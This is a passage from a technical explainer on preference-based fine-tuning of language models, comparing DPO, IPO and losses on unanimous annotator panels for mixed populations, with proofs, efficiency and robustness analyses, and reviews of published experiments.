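|---|---|---|
| Logistic, −log σ(3h) | −0.333 | 0.417 |
| Logistic without the factor n, −log σ(h) | −1 | 0.269 |
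| Exponential with the wrong scale, e^(−h) | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| Logistic with a required gap of 1, −log σ(3h − 1) | −0.55 | 0.366 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − h) | −1 | 0.269 |
| IPO, (h − 1/2)² | −0.231 | 0.442 |

All of them favour y1, because most unanimous panels do, but only the first fits the average margin correctly. The second and third always fit 3 and 1.5 times that margin, so a different β would correct their scale.

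Between h = −1 and h = 1, the hinge loss has slope −1 on panels unanimous for y2 and +1 on panels unanimous for y1, so the condition ℓ₁′ = −e^(−nθ)ℓ₀′ holds only at θ = 0. The expected hinge loss has its minimum at h = −1 whether 27% or 49% of unanimous panels favour y2. Rescaling h would move the minimum, but it would still be the same for both shares.

IPO's squared loss fails for a different reason. On unanimous panels, its minimiser is h = η − 1/2, which does change with the share. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) proves that a loss's own minimiser determines which link can make it proper. For IPO, that link is linear. It would suit a population in which the share of unanimous panels rises linearly with the average margin, but under the Bradley–Terry model the share follows σ(nm). The hinge loss has no suitable link, because its minimiser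 is either +1 or −1 for nearly every value of η.

Rescaling IPO's targets from ±1/2 to ±2/n makes the fitted value (4/n)(η − 1/2), which is close to the average margin when margins are small. In the running example this gives −0.308. But the fitted value can never go beyond ±2/n, or ±0.667 with three types, so it is badly wrong on pairs where one response has a much higher average reward. Fitting with squared error on q has no such limit because it compares the panels with a predicted probability, whereas IPO compares them directly with h.

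### Choice models and convexity when there is one type

With one type, every panel has a single member, so it is always unanimous. The condition on the two losses still applies, and *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much freedom it leaves. The paper replaces the Bradley–Terry model with a general choice model in which a person chooses y2 with probability F(margin), where F can be any strictly increasing function that meets a mild condition. People can also decline to choose, so F(t) and F(−t) may add up to less than 1.

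Their main theorem says that any increasing loss can be combined with any such choice model. Choose an increasing function ℓ₀(h) as the loss when the annotator prefers y1. There is then a companion loss for annotators who prefer y2 that makes the pair strictly proper. When the functions are differentiable, the companion satisfies

ℓ₁′(h) = −[(1 − F(h))/F(h)] ℓ₀′(h),

which is the condition for unanimous panels with F(h) in place of σ(nh). The theorem requires ℓ₀ to increase but not to be convex. For one pair, consistency depends only on where the slope changes sign, and a non-convex loss can have the same sign change as a convex one.

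Zhou and colleagues conclude that developers can stop worrying about the choice model, since every increasing loss works with all of them. That conclusion is too broad for DPO-style training, which applies one function to both kinds of label. If the loss is ψ(h) when y1 wins, it is ψ(−h) when y2 wins, and the companion is no longer free. When people always choose, setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

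F(h)/(1 − F(h)) = ψ′(h)/ψ′(−h).

The loss therefore determines the choice model for which it is consistent. For ψ(h) = log(1 + e^h), the ratio is e^h and the model is Bradley–Terry. For ψ(h) = e^h, the ratio is e^(2h), so if everyone has a margin of 1, the fitted value is 1/2. To use an arbitrary ψ with the Bradley–Terry model, a developer has to apply the companion loss to one of the two labels.

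This affects the non-convex loss that Zhou and colleagues test. If u is h measured in favour of the chosen response, their loss is e^(−u) when u is at least log(2/a) and a − (a²/4)e^u when u is lower, so it levels off towards a constant a when the model ranks the pair badly wrong. If developers apply this function to both labels, the ratio of slopes can't exceed (a/2)². With a = 3 the limit is 2.25, so whenever more than 69% of people choose the same response, the expected loss keeps falling as h grows and has no finite minimum. With a = 6 this happens above 90%. Non-convexity alone doesn't cause the problem, since the squared error on q is also non-convex and is consistent.

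In what they call a toy experiment, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and used another language model as the judge. The new loss beat the exponential loss 53.0% of the time with a = 3, 54.5% with a = 6 and 44.6% with a = 10. These figures are averages of only two runs. The new loss approaches the exponential as a grows, so the result for a = 10 should be the closest to 50%, but it is the furthest away. Differences of this size may therefore be mostly noise.

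They also generalise the penalty for leaving the reference policy. DPO uses the KL divergence, but other Bregman divergences also allow the hard-to-compute normalising constant to cancel. Another function of the two policies then replaces the difference in log-ratios in h. One example, which Zhou and colleagues associate with a method called ORPO, uses log(π(y)/(1 − π(y))) in place of log π(y). Developers could use this version of h with unanimous panels too. Unlike changing w, which affects only how training reaches the optimal policy, this would change which policy is optimal. In the running example with β = 1, the best policy under the new penalty gives y2 a probability of 0.458 instead of 0.417.

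With several types, F can no longer be chosen freely. Suppose a person with margin t prefers y2 with probability F(t) and y1 with probability F(−t) = 1 − F(t), and let g(t) be the logarithm of F(t)/F(−t). Among unanimous panels, the log-odds of y2 are g(m₁) + … + g(mₙ). For this sum to determine the average margin, it must depend only on m₁ + … + mₙ. This condition is again Cauchy's functional equation, so if F is continuous, g(t) must be a constant times t. The choice model must then be Bradley–Terry, up to the scale of the rewards.

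For example, suppose F is the cumulative normal curve, another common model of choice. If two types both have a margin of 1, 96.6% of unanimous panels favour y2. If their margins are 0 and 2, the average margin is still 1, but the share is 97.7%. No loss that uses only the shares of unanimous panels could give the correct average in both populations.

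## Why must these losses discard every disagreement?

In the running example, 95.5% of panels are split, so a loss on unanimous panels ignores nearly all the labels that developers pay for. Shirali and colleagues looked for a consistent loss that also uses the split panels and proved that none exists under the following premises:

- The total loss is an average over panels. A panel's contribution depends only on its votes and on the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give the two responses.
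- Each panel has one label from each type, and all types are equally common.
- Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model within each type.
- There are more than three types.
- The loss has to be consistent whatever the types' margins are.

Under these premises, the loss on a split panel must be the same for every policy. Its gradient is therefore zero, so deleting the split panels doesn't affect training.

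Suppose a population has three types with margins of +10, +10 and −21. The average is −1/3, and in 99.99% of panels the first two types choose y2 and the third chooses y1. If the third margin is −17 instead, the average is +1, but 99.99% of panels still split the same way. If the loss on such a panel were lowest at some h, it would pull the fit towards that h in both populations, although the correct h is −1/3 in the first and +1 in the second. To avoid this, the loss on these panels must be constant in h.

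### The published proof

Shirali and colleagues' proof has three lemmas. The first two show that the loss depends on the policy only through h, and that its expected slope over all 2ⁿ ways a panel can vote is zero when h equals the average margin. The previous section used these two conditions.

The third lemma shows in two steps that the slope on every split panel is zero. The first step starts with a split panel and one type whose vote could change without making the panel unanimous. The other types get margins that sum to zero but are so extreme that these types almost always vote as they do on this panel. Only two panels then remain likely, the original and the one with the changed vote. The zero-slope condition therefore has only two terms and fixes the ratio of the two panels' slopes.

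The second step leaves two types free. The remaining types must include at least one vote for each response, so that all four possible panels are split, which is why the proof needs four types. Using the ratios from the first step, the condition reduces to

slope × (2p − 1)(2q − 1) = 0,

where p and q are the free types' probabilities of choosing y2. Since p and q can both differ from one half, the slope must be zero.

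The first step of the printed proof contains a small error. With four types, its balancing condition can't make the three extreme margins cancel. Choosing margins that sum to zero, as described here, fixes the error.

### A shorter proof

The following calculation gives the same result and also covers the cases of two and three types. Let a_u = e^(−m_u) be the odds that type u prefers y1. The product of these odds is c = e^(−nm), so fixing the average margin m fixes c.

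For a set S of types, let g_S be the slope, at h = m, of the loss on a panel where the types in S choose y1 and the rest choose y2. Dividing this panel's probability by the probability of unanimity for y2 leaves the product of a_u over the types in S. The zero-slope condition becomes

Σ g_S × (product of a_u over S) = 0,

where the sum runs over all sets S. The slopes g_S are the same for every population with average margin m, so this equation must hold for all positive odds whose product is c.

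With two types, a₂ = c/a₁. Write g₀ for the slope when nobody chooses y1 and g₁₂ for the slope when both types do. Multiplying the condition by a₁ gives

g₁a₁² + (g₀ + c g₁₂)a₁ + c g₂ = 0.

A quadratic has at most two roots unless all its coefficients are zero, and this one must equal zero for every positive a₁. So g₁ and g₂, the slopes on the two split panels, are zero. The middle coefficient then gives g₀ = −c g₁₂, which is the condition on unanimous panels from the previous section. *Identification in a Binary Choice Panel Data Model with a Predetermined Covariate* (2023) uses the same argument in economics, turning a relation between logistic probabilities into a quadratic that can't be zero at three points.

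With three types, replacing a₃ by c/(a₁a₂) turns the eight products into

1, a₁, a₂, a₁a₂, c/(a₁a₂), c/a₂, c/a₁ and c.

Only the first and last, which belong to the unanimous panels, are multiples of each other. The rest have different powers of a₁ and a₂, so their sum can't be zero for all positive values unless each coefficient is zero. The same substitution works for any larger number of types. The theorem's requirement of more than three types therefore comes from the published proof. The shorter proof assumes that the loss has a slope everywhere, but unlike the published one, it doesn't need extreme margins.

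The economics paper *Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects* (Dano, Honoré and Weidner, 2025) gives a general rule for repeated yes-or-no decisions that depend on unknown traits of each person. Two sequences of decisions are informative together only if the unknown traits cancel from the ratio of their probabilities. Here the unknowns are the types' deviations from the average margin, d_u = m_u − m, which sum to zero. They cancel for every possible set of deviations only if all types switch their votes in the same direction, so one panel must be unanimous for y2 and the other for y1.

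In ordinary panel data, by contrast, the useful observations are those where the outcome changes. If a researcher wants to know how a change in wages affects whether people work, the unknown trait is each person's general tendency to work, so only people who worked in one year but not the other are informative. With user types, the unknowns are the differences between types, so agreement is informative instead. Dano and colleagues also review methods that combine more than two outcomes, which sometimes work when no two outcomes are enough. The shorter proof rules these out too, because it allows any combination of panels.

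### What the discarded labels cost

The number of labels needed for one usable comparison depends on how many types there are and how much they differ.

| Population | Panels per unanimous panel | Labels per unanimous panel |
|---|---|---|
| Three types, all with a margin of +0.205 | 3.9 | 12 |
| Running example | 22 | 67 |
| Ten types, all indifferent | 512 | 5,120 |
| Ten types, five with +2 and five with −2 | 39,000 | 390,000 |

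The pairs on which types disagree most, and where the choice of loss matters most, therefore contribute least often.

These figures overstate the loss of information when there are few types, because a unanimous panel carries more information than an ordinary label. The share of unanimous panels that favour y2 is σ(nm), so it responds n times as strongly to m as a single person's choice would. With 1,000 panels on the pair in the running example, the standard error of the estimated average margin is 0.112 using only the unanimous panels, and 0.088 if the developer estimates each type's margin from all its labels and then averages. Using only unanimous panels therefore requires about 1.6 times as many panels for the same precision, even though it discards 95.5% of them.

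For n indifferent types, the first method needs 2^(n−1)/n times as many panels. That factor is 1.3 for three types, 51 for ten and more than 26,000 for twenty.

If developers collect only one panel per pair and assume nothing about how the types differ, the split panels may contain no usable information. With two types, the margins are m + d and m − d. The first type chooses y2 with probability σ(d + m), and the second chooses y1 with probability σ(d − m). This is economists' standard model of two decisions by one person, with d as the person's unknown trait. In that model, according to *Identification and Estimation of Average Causal Effects in Fixed Effects Logit Models* (2021), the logistic loss on the informative outcomes reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound, so no well-behaved estimator can have a lower variance in large samples without assuming something about d. The split panels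 become useful if developers collect more labels on each pair or model how each type's rewards depend on the text.

### Which premises can developers relax?

The easiest premise to relax is the single label per type. If each of three types gives five labels on a pair, a developer can form 5³ = 125 different panels from them and average the loss over all of these. Let s_u be the share of type u's labels that favour y2. The averaged loss is

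(product of all s_u) × ℓ₁(h) + (product of all 1 − s_u) × ℓ₀(h),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the losses on panels unanimous for y2 and for y1. Because the labels are independent, the expected loss is the same as for a single panel, so the averaged loss is still consistent.

A pair now contributes unless one type's labels all favour y1 and another's all favour y2. In the running example, 45% of pairs would contribute, compared with 20% if the developer kept the same 15 labels in five separate panels. On a single pair, the logistic version is minimised at the average of the types' log-odds, log(s_u/(1 − s_u)). The developer would get the same value by estimating each type separately, so recombining the labels recovers all the lost precision. But few preference datasets have several labels from each group on the same pair.

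When types have unequal population shares, one label per type is not enough. Suppose one type makes up two thirds of the population and another one third. Margins of (1, −2) and (−1, 2) both give a weighted average of zero, but y2 wins 27% of unanimous panels in the first case and 73% in the second. No loss with a nonzero slope at h = 0 could therefore have its only minimum there in both cases. Giving each type seats in proportion to its share, as described earlier, solves this but can require large panels. In the Pew survey question about electric vehicles, 45% of respondents were Republican, 48% were Democratic and 7% were neither. A panel of six Republicans, seven Democrats and one person who is neither would roughly match these shares, but if everyone were indifferent, only one such panel in 8,192 would be unanimous.

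Split panels are useless under other choice models too, so the Bradley–Terry premise matters for a different reason. The example with margins of +10, +10 and −21 relies only on people with strong preferences choosing almost deterministically. For any split of a panel and any average margin, some population has that average and almost always produces that split. The loss on that split must therefore be at its minimum at every value of h, so it is constant. This argument works for two or more types and doesn't require the loss to be differentiable.

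Under Bradley–Terry, the unanimous panels are enough for a consistent loss. With the cumulative normal curve (the probit model), two types with an average margin of 1 can produce different shares for y2 among unanimous panels, as in the previous section's example. A smooth, consistent loss must have zero slope at h = 1 for both shares, so ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ must each have zero slope there. The same holds at every other nonzero average, so the loss is flat and no consistent loss exists.

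Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Mugnier (2020), in *Fixed Effects Binary Choice Models with Three or More Periods*, discuss Gary Chamberlain's similar 2010 theorem. Under this theorem, when each person makes two decisions and the explanatory variables are bounded, the effect of those variables is identified in general only if choices are logistic. Davezies and colleagues show that other choice models also work with three or more decisions. That exception doesn't help here because all of one person's decisions share a single unknown trait, whereas each additional user type adds its own unknown margin.

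Developers can also let the loss depend on more than the policy. If they knew each type's deviation d_u from the average margin, they could add −log σ(h + d_u) for every label in favour of y2 and −log σ(−h − d_u) for every label in favour of y1. The expected loss would be lowest at the average margin, and it would use every label, including those from split panels. In the running example, h = −1/3 then reproduces all three types' choice probabilities. Setting every deviation to zero gives ordinary DPO. But the deviations differ from pair to pair, so developers would need a model of each type's rewards to estimate them.

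### Averaging a reward model for each type

Once developers have such models, they can use them more directly. Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward model to each type's labels, averaging the models' rewards, relabelling the comparisons with the average and then running DPO. Everyone within a type shares one reward function, so the ordinary logistic loss is consistent for each model. This method uses every label and lets different types label different pairs, so developers only need to know each annotator's type and don't need panels.

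The relabelling has to preserve the size of the average margin. The table shows what DPO would learn in the running example from three ways of relabelling, if all three reward models were correct.

| New label | Fitted h | Probability of y2 at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| y2 with probability σ(average margin) | −0.333 | 0.417 |
| Always the response with the higher average reward | No finite minimum | Falls towards 0 |
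| y2 with the average of the types' choice probabilities | +0.205 | 0.551 |

Only the first method gives the average-reward policy. Developers can include both possible labels in the loss, weighted by their probabilities, to avoid the randomness of drawing labels. The third method reproduces the pooled choices, so it repeats DPO's original error.

Developers also shouldn't standardise each model's scores before averaging. If they divided each type's margin by its absolute size, the margins would become +1, +1 and −1, and the average would favour y2.

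Errors in the reward models carry over to the policy. The error in the average margin is the average of the models' errors. If three models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average has an error of about 0.29. But if all three models overrate long answers by 0.5, the average does too. Relabelling more pairs needs no annotators, but it can't correct these errors. A small β magnifies them. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.3 in the average margin changes the odds between two responses by a factor of 20.

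The most consequential errors can be hard to detect. If the third type's model learns a margin of −3 instead of −4, the average margin becomes zero and the preference for y1 disappears. The model still ranks the pair correctly for that type, and its predicted chance that the type chooses y2 is 4.7% instead of 1.8%. Developers would need many labels to notice this difference. If each type labels the pair equally often, the third type's estimated margin accounts for 81% of the variance of the estimated average margin. Collecting 59% of the labels from that type would reduce this variance by 23% without requiring more labels.

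Shirali and colleagues describe this approach as consistent and sample-efficient when developers can learn each type's rewards. They cite a 2024 paper by Frick and colleagues as evidence that relabelling followed by DPO works in practice. Their own experiments don't test the approach with separate reward models for several types, so its performance in a mixed population remains uncertain.

The approach also requires developers to train and store a model for each type. Ten reward models with 8 billion parameters each would take up about 160 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) points to a design that needs fewer resources, citing strong evidence that a few shared factors, with separate coefficients for each user, can often represent individual rewards. Developers can then calculate the average reward from the shared factors and the average of the coefficients.

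If annotators' types are unknown, developers have to infer them first. They could use questionnaires, as Shirali and colleagues suggest, or an algorithm such as Chidambaram and colleagues' EM-DPO. Mistakes in inferring the types also affect the average.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, object that developers must choose the groups in advance and retrain when new people have different preferences. They propose a single transformer that infers a new person's reward from a few of that person's comparisons, supplied as input. They prove that a model with one layer of linear attention can't do this correctly for everyone from choices alone, even with unlimited examples, so they add response times. The model in the proof averages the person's choices, weighted by feature differences, and applies a fixed matrix to the result. That average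 isn't a linear function of the person's tastes, so no single matrix can recover everyone's. The limit comes from the architecture, although Sun and colleagues attribute it to binary choices. If rewards are linear and the comparisons vary enough, an ordinary logistic fit to one person's choices recovers that person's reward as the data grow.

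## How do the losses compare in data use, robustness and experiments?

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, all the consistent losses on unanimous panels lead to the same policy. On a single pair, the choice of weight function w makes no difference even with limited data. The slope of the total loss is proportional to w(h) times the gap between the predicted share q and the observed share, so every loss in the family fits the log-odds of the observed share divided by n, the number of types. The weights matter when one set of parameters must fit many pairs, as in any real reward model or policy.

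### Which weight uses the data best?

Suppose a model has one unknown parameter θ and gives each pair a margin of h = θx, where x is a known difference in features. Let z be 1 for a panel unanimous for y2 and 0 for a panel unanimous for y1. Minimising a loss with weight w means solving

Σ w x (q − z) = 0,

where the sum runs over unanimous panels. Write v for q(1 − q), the variance of z. If the model is correct, the variance of the estimated θ in a large sample is

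Σ w²x²v / (n Σ w x²v)².

The numerator is the noise in the equation, and the denominator is the square of the equation's sensitivity to θ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σ w x²v)² is at most Σ w²x²v times Σ x²v, so the variance is at least 1/(n² Σ x²v). A loss reaches this minimum only if its weight is the same on every pair that carries information. The logistic loss reaches it in every dataset because its weight is always n. This loss is the negative log-likelihood of the unanimous verdicts, so this follows from the general result that maximum likelihood is efficient.

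The following example has three types and two kinds of pair, A with x = 1 and B with x = 4. Each kind of pair has the same number of unanimous panels. In the second column, the true average margins are 0.5 for A and 2 for B, which θ = 0.5 fits exactly. In the last two columns, they are 0.2 for A and 2 for B, which no single θ fits.

| Loss | Panels needed relative to logistic | Fitted margin on A (true value 0.2) | Fitted margin on B (true value 2) |
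|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 0.32 | 1.27 |
| Exponential | 2.3 | 0.39 | 1.56 |
| Squared error on q | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| Shirali and colleagues' second loss | 3.7 | 0.45 | 1.80 |

When the model is correct, the exponential loss needs more than twice as many panels as the logistic loss to reach the same accuracy. It gives pair B about eight times the weight of pair A, so the 0.2% of unanimous panels on B that favour the less popular response move the estimate a lot. Squared error gives B almost no weight but loses little accuracy, because A provides about four fifths of the information.

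When the model is wrong, each weight leads to a different policy, and more data doesn't remove the differences. Squared error stays close to the truth on A, where the two responses are nearly tied, while the exponential loss stays close on B, where the difference is large. The efficiency argument for the logistic loss no longer settles the choice, because the losses now estimate different things. A developer has a reason to prefer squared error if they mainly want to get close calls right, or the exponential loss if they want to avoid underestimating large differences.

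### Badly misjudged panels and careless labels

The losses also differ in the size of their gradient in h when a panel unanimously prefers y2 but the model strongly favours y1. The table gives this size for three types.

| Loss | h = 0 | h = −2 | h = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Exponential | 1.5 | 30 | 605 |
| Squared error on q | 0.75 | 0.015 | 0.00004 |
| Shirali and colleagues' second loss | 0.5 | 42 | 2,875 |

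The logistic gradient never exceeds n. The exponential loss's gradient grows like e^(n|h|/2), and the second loss's grows like e^((n−1)|h|) when there is more than one type. With three types, one mislabelled panel at h = −4 produces about as large a gradient under the second loss as 960 such panels would under the logistic loss. Squared error has the opposite problem, because training hardly corrects the model when the model is wrong and the panel is right. Training from the reference policy starts at h = 0, where all four gradients are moderate, so these differences appear only once some margins have become large.

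A bounded gradient doesn't protect a loss from careless labelling, though. Suppose some share of labels in the running example are random clicks.

| Share of random labels | Fit on unanimous panels | DPO's fit on pooled choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.333 | +0.205 |
| 1% | −0.267 | +0.203 |
| 5% | −0.110 | +0.195 |
| 10% | −0.016 | +0.184 |

The fit on unanimous panels changes sign and favours y2 when the rate of random clicking is just above 11%. With 10% random clicking, the third type chooses y2 6.6% of the time instead of 1.8%, as if its margin were −2.6 instead of −4. DPO's fit barely changes, but it was wrong even without random clicking.

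No choice of w helps against random clicks, since every loss in the family fits the same value on an isolated pair. Averaging separate reward models for each type has the same weakness, but a developer who knows the rate of random clicks can build it into each type's choice probabilities. Sensitivity to random clicks is probably a more serious practical concern than the choice between the logistic loss and its relatives, because the consistent losses depend on rare choices to measure strong objections.

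### Curvature and the learned policy

A loss that is nearly flat around its minimum only weakly penalizes errors in the margins. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) quantifies this for DPO, IPO and related methods. If the curvature of the loss is at least c, an error of e in a margin raises the loss by at least ce²/2, so a policy whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum has an average squared error of at most 2ε/c. For small ε, the paper's bound on the KL divergence between the best policy and the trained one is roughly proportional to √(Cε/c), where C is larger when the dataset poorly covers the best policy's responses.

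The curvature of the ordinary logistic loss, σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), falls from 0.25 at h = 0 to 0.000045 at h = 10, while IPO's squared loss has constant curvature. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the squared loss is better in this respect, but concede that its underlying choice model, in which probabilities rise linearly with margins, is less realistic than Bradley–Terry.

The experiment used TL;DR, a standard dataset for training models to summarise online posts, with a 770-million-parameter T5 model and Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. The logistic versions peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared-loss versions stayed near their best. Under the logistic loss, the model's probabilities for both the preferred and the rejected summaries fell sharply, with the rejected ones falling faster. Leaving out the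 reference policy made the squared-loss results slightly but consistently worse.

By the end of training, the average difference in log-ratios between the two summaries was about 73 for DPO, which uses the logistic loss, and 4.7 for IPO, which uses the squared loss. Part of that gap comes from β, which was 0.1 for DPO (its best value) and 0.5 in the reported IPO results. The values of h, which includes β, are about 7.3 and 2.3. DPO still went much further into the flat region of its loss, which fits the theory, but the result comes from one small model and one task.

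The study does not consider mixed populations. It assumes that a single policy minimises the expected loss on every pair at once. With the logistic loss, pooled choices from several types usually violate this assumption. Verdicts from unanimous panels can satisfy it because they follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the study's argument also applies to the logistic loss on panels.

| Curvature of the expected loss | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 2 |
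|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, single choices | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Logistic, unanimous panels of three | 2.25 | 0.41 | 0.022 |

The panel loss starts out more curved but flattens much sooner. If the average margin is 1, five unanimous panels of three all favour y2 78% of the time, whereas five single choices from people who share that margin all favour it 21% of the time. When every label on a pair favours y2, the loss keeps falling as h grows. Developers who train on unanimous panels may therefore need early stopping or a penalty on large margins even more than DPO users do.

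Switching to the squared loss from this study would not solve the problem, because that loss is inconsistent on unanimous panels. Squared error on q would not solve it either, because it flattens faster than the logistic loss. High curvature alone does not make a loss efficient. When margins are large, the exponential loss is more curved around its minimum than the logistic loss, but its gradients are also noisier, so it needed 2.3 times as many panels in the earlier example.

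### A simulation with 40 prompts

Shirali and colleagues first compared their methods in a setting small enough to plot the whole policy. It has 40 prompts and 40 responses, both numbered from 1 to 40 and arranged in a circle. There are three equally common types. For every prompt, one type's favourite response has the same number as the prompt, another's is 10 places before it, and the third's is 10 places after it. A type's reward falls linearly with distance from its favourite until it reaches zero. Simulated annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1.

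The rewards are set so that the average-reward policy prefers responses about 10 places to either side of the prompt's number. DPO instead preferred responses close to that number, and its ranking largely followed the Borda count.

First-order corrected DPO, which uses two labels from each person, did better. At a correction strength of α = 1, it already favoured the two outer positions, and larger values of α brought the policy closer to the optimum. The simulation supports the correction, but in a more favourable setting than an isolated pair, because each response appears in many comparisons.

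Training with the logistic loss on unanimous panels produced a policy close to the average-reward policy, even though it discarded every panel with a disagreement. Shirali and colleagues attribute the remaining deviations to limited data and imperfect optimisation. The dataset was large and the annotators matched the model exactly, so the experiment confirms the theory but does not test how well the loss performs with scarce or unreliable labels.

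### Fine-tuning Llama 3 on relabelled data

The larger experiment uses prompts and responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Shirali and colleagues replaced the original labels with simulated ones from three types of annotator, whose rewards depend only on the total number of tokens in the prompt and response. One type prefers long texts, one prefers short texts and one prefers medium-length texts. Removing long examples left 160,800 training pairs and 17,104 test pairs.

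The experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, fine-tuned for one epoch with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The ordinary reward model and DPO used one label per pair, given by a randomly chosen type. The panel loss used labels on which all three types agreed. Each method was scored by how often its learned reward, or its policy's induced reward, ordered a test pair the same way as the true average reward.

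| Random seed | Reward model, ordinary loss | Reward model, panel loss | Policy, DPO | Policy, panel loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.3% | 95.3% | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| 1 | 85.4% | 92.0% | 67.6% | 69.6% |
| 2 | 88.5% | 94.6% | 68.8% | 75.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 93.6% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 93.9% | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 89.6% | 93.9% | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The panel loss did better with every seed, by an average of 4.3 percentage points in both settings. The size of the gain is uncertain, especially for policies. Treating runs with the same seed as matched pairs gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 8.3 points for policies and 1.8 to 6.8 points for reward models. Shirali and colleagues also describe the gain as 368 additional test cases, which implies about 8,560 test pairs, half the number they report.

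The panel method used far more labels than DPO in this comparison. Both methods saw the same 160,800 pairs, but DPO used one label for each, while the panel method drew three labels at a time until all three agreed. The type that prefers long texts and the type that prefers short ones have opposing preferences, so a panel is unanimous at most half the time. Each pair therefore took at least six labels on average, or at least about 965,000 in total. With only DPO's 160,800 labels, the panel method would have labelled at most about 26,800 pairs.

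More annotation also makes the labels less noisy. If all three types had an average margin of 0.5 on some pair, a single label would favour the better response 62% of the time, and a label all three agreed on would favour it 82% of the time. Some of the 4.3-point gain may therefore come from less noise rather than from removing DPO's bias towards the Borda count. A useful control would give DPO several labels per pair, to match the panel method's annotation budget. If DPO's accuracy then levelled off below the panel method's, the remaining gap would be better evidence of bias.

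The policies were much less accurate than the reward models under both losses. One likely reason is the uniform reference policy, which makes a policy's induced reward equal to β times the log-probability of the response plus a constant. Longer responses start with lower log-probabilities because they contain more tokens, and one epoch may not be enough to overcome this difference when the target depends on length. Length is also an unusually simple preference. The experiment does not cover corrected DPO, the other losses in the family, or separate reward models for each type.

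### Evidence from real annotators

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the panel loss with human annotators, and existing datasets make one difficult. According to *MixDPO* (2026), HH-RLHF relied on about 115 annotators and doesn't record who gave which label. PRISM has more than 1,500 annotators and Community Alignment, a newer multilingual dataset, has 3,196. Both include background information about their annotators, so they could be used to train separate reward models for different groups. Panels are harder to form, because PRISM's participants judged answers in their own conversations and so rarely labelled the same pair.

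Tests of methods that aim for average reward have mostly used simulated people, such as the language-model personas used by Aouad and colleagues. Echenique and colleagues used human choices, but these were between payments rather than model responses.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) provides evidence from real annotators that bears on the assumptions behind these losses. It used the scores from 0 to 100 that PRISM's participants gave to individual answers. A reward model trained on everyone's preferences predicted these scores with a typical error of 25.5 points. Fitting a separate scale and baseline for each of 1,394 people, and pulling these towards the population average for people with few ratings, reduced the error to 23.3. People evidently use rating scales differently, so averaging their raw scores as if they were comparable is risky.

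This adjustment left the accuracy on pairs unchanged at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting a person's scale doesn't change the order of two answers, so it can't correct the rankings of a pooled reward model. Raj also tested whether six background features, including age, education and politics, explained the differences in scale and baseline. Only gender had a detectable effect, explaining under 2% of the variation in baselines. These results concern how people use a scale, not which answers they like. If the same is true of preferences, panels built from demographic groups would not contain people who share a reward function.

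More fundamentally, annotators may not have stable rewards at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports systematic inconsistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points. The reversals may be partly due to inconsistent annotators holding different views from those who remained. But such directional errors are a problem for every method that infers rewards from choices. The earlier calculation with random clicks suggests that losses on unanimous panels could be among the most sensitive to them.

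### The methods side by side

The guarantees in this table hold only under the listed assumptions, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. "Pairs" means anonymous comparisons of two responses.

| Method | Target | Data needed | Main assumption | Guarantee | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or reward model with logistic loss | Shared reward | Pairs | Everyone has the same reward function | Optimal policy if the assumption holds, otherwise the Borda ranking | Underweights strong preferences and depends on sampling |
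| IPO | Borda count | Pairs | Sampled alternatives are the relevant ones | Correct ranking and differences in Borda count | Ignores much of the strength of preferences |
| Nash learning | Policy that wins at least half its comparisons | Pairs | Win rates are the right standard | Best worst-case distortion | A weak majority overrides a strong minority |
| Sign estimator, Soft Kemeny | Ranking by average reward, or Kemeny ranking | Pairs | For average reward, tastes are symmetric around their average | Correct ranking but not the size of differences | Skewed populations, and a loss that is hard to optimise |
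| SA-DPO | Correct order of each pair | Pairs | Annotators mostly agree | Upper bound on ranking errors | Bound is too weak when people disagree |
| Relative density ratio optimisation | Distribution of preferred responses | Responses labelled good or bad | Every prompt has the same share of preferred responses | Recovers that distribution | Not the policy with the highest average reward |
| First-order corrected DPO | Average reward, approximately | Two labels per person | Margins vary little between people | None | Can keep the wrong sign |
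| Response-time estimator | Average reward | Pairs with decision times | Drift-diffusion model with the same boundary for everyone | Consistent | Reading time and unequal caution |
| EM-DPO | Smallest maximum regret | Three-way choices, or many labels per person | Linear rewards and varied features | Tastes are identifiable | Training may not find the types |
| Logistic loss on unanimous panels | Average-reward policy | One label from every type on each pair | Bradley–Terry within types and independent labels | Consistent, and most efficient in its family | Discards split panels and is sensitive to careless labels |
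| Other weights on unanimous panels | Average-reward policy | Same as above | Same as above | Consistent | Less efficient, with exploding or vanishing gradients in the examples here |
| Averaged reward models | Average-reward policy | Labels with known types | Bradley–Terry within types, with comparable noise | Consistent, and uses every label | Errors in extreme margins, and the cost of several models |
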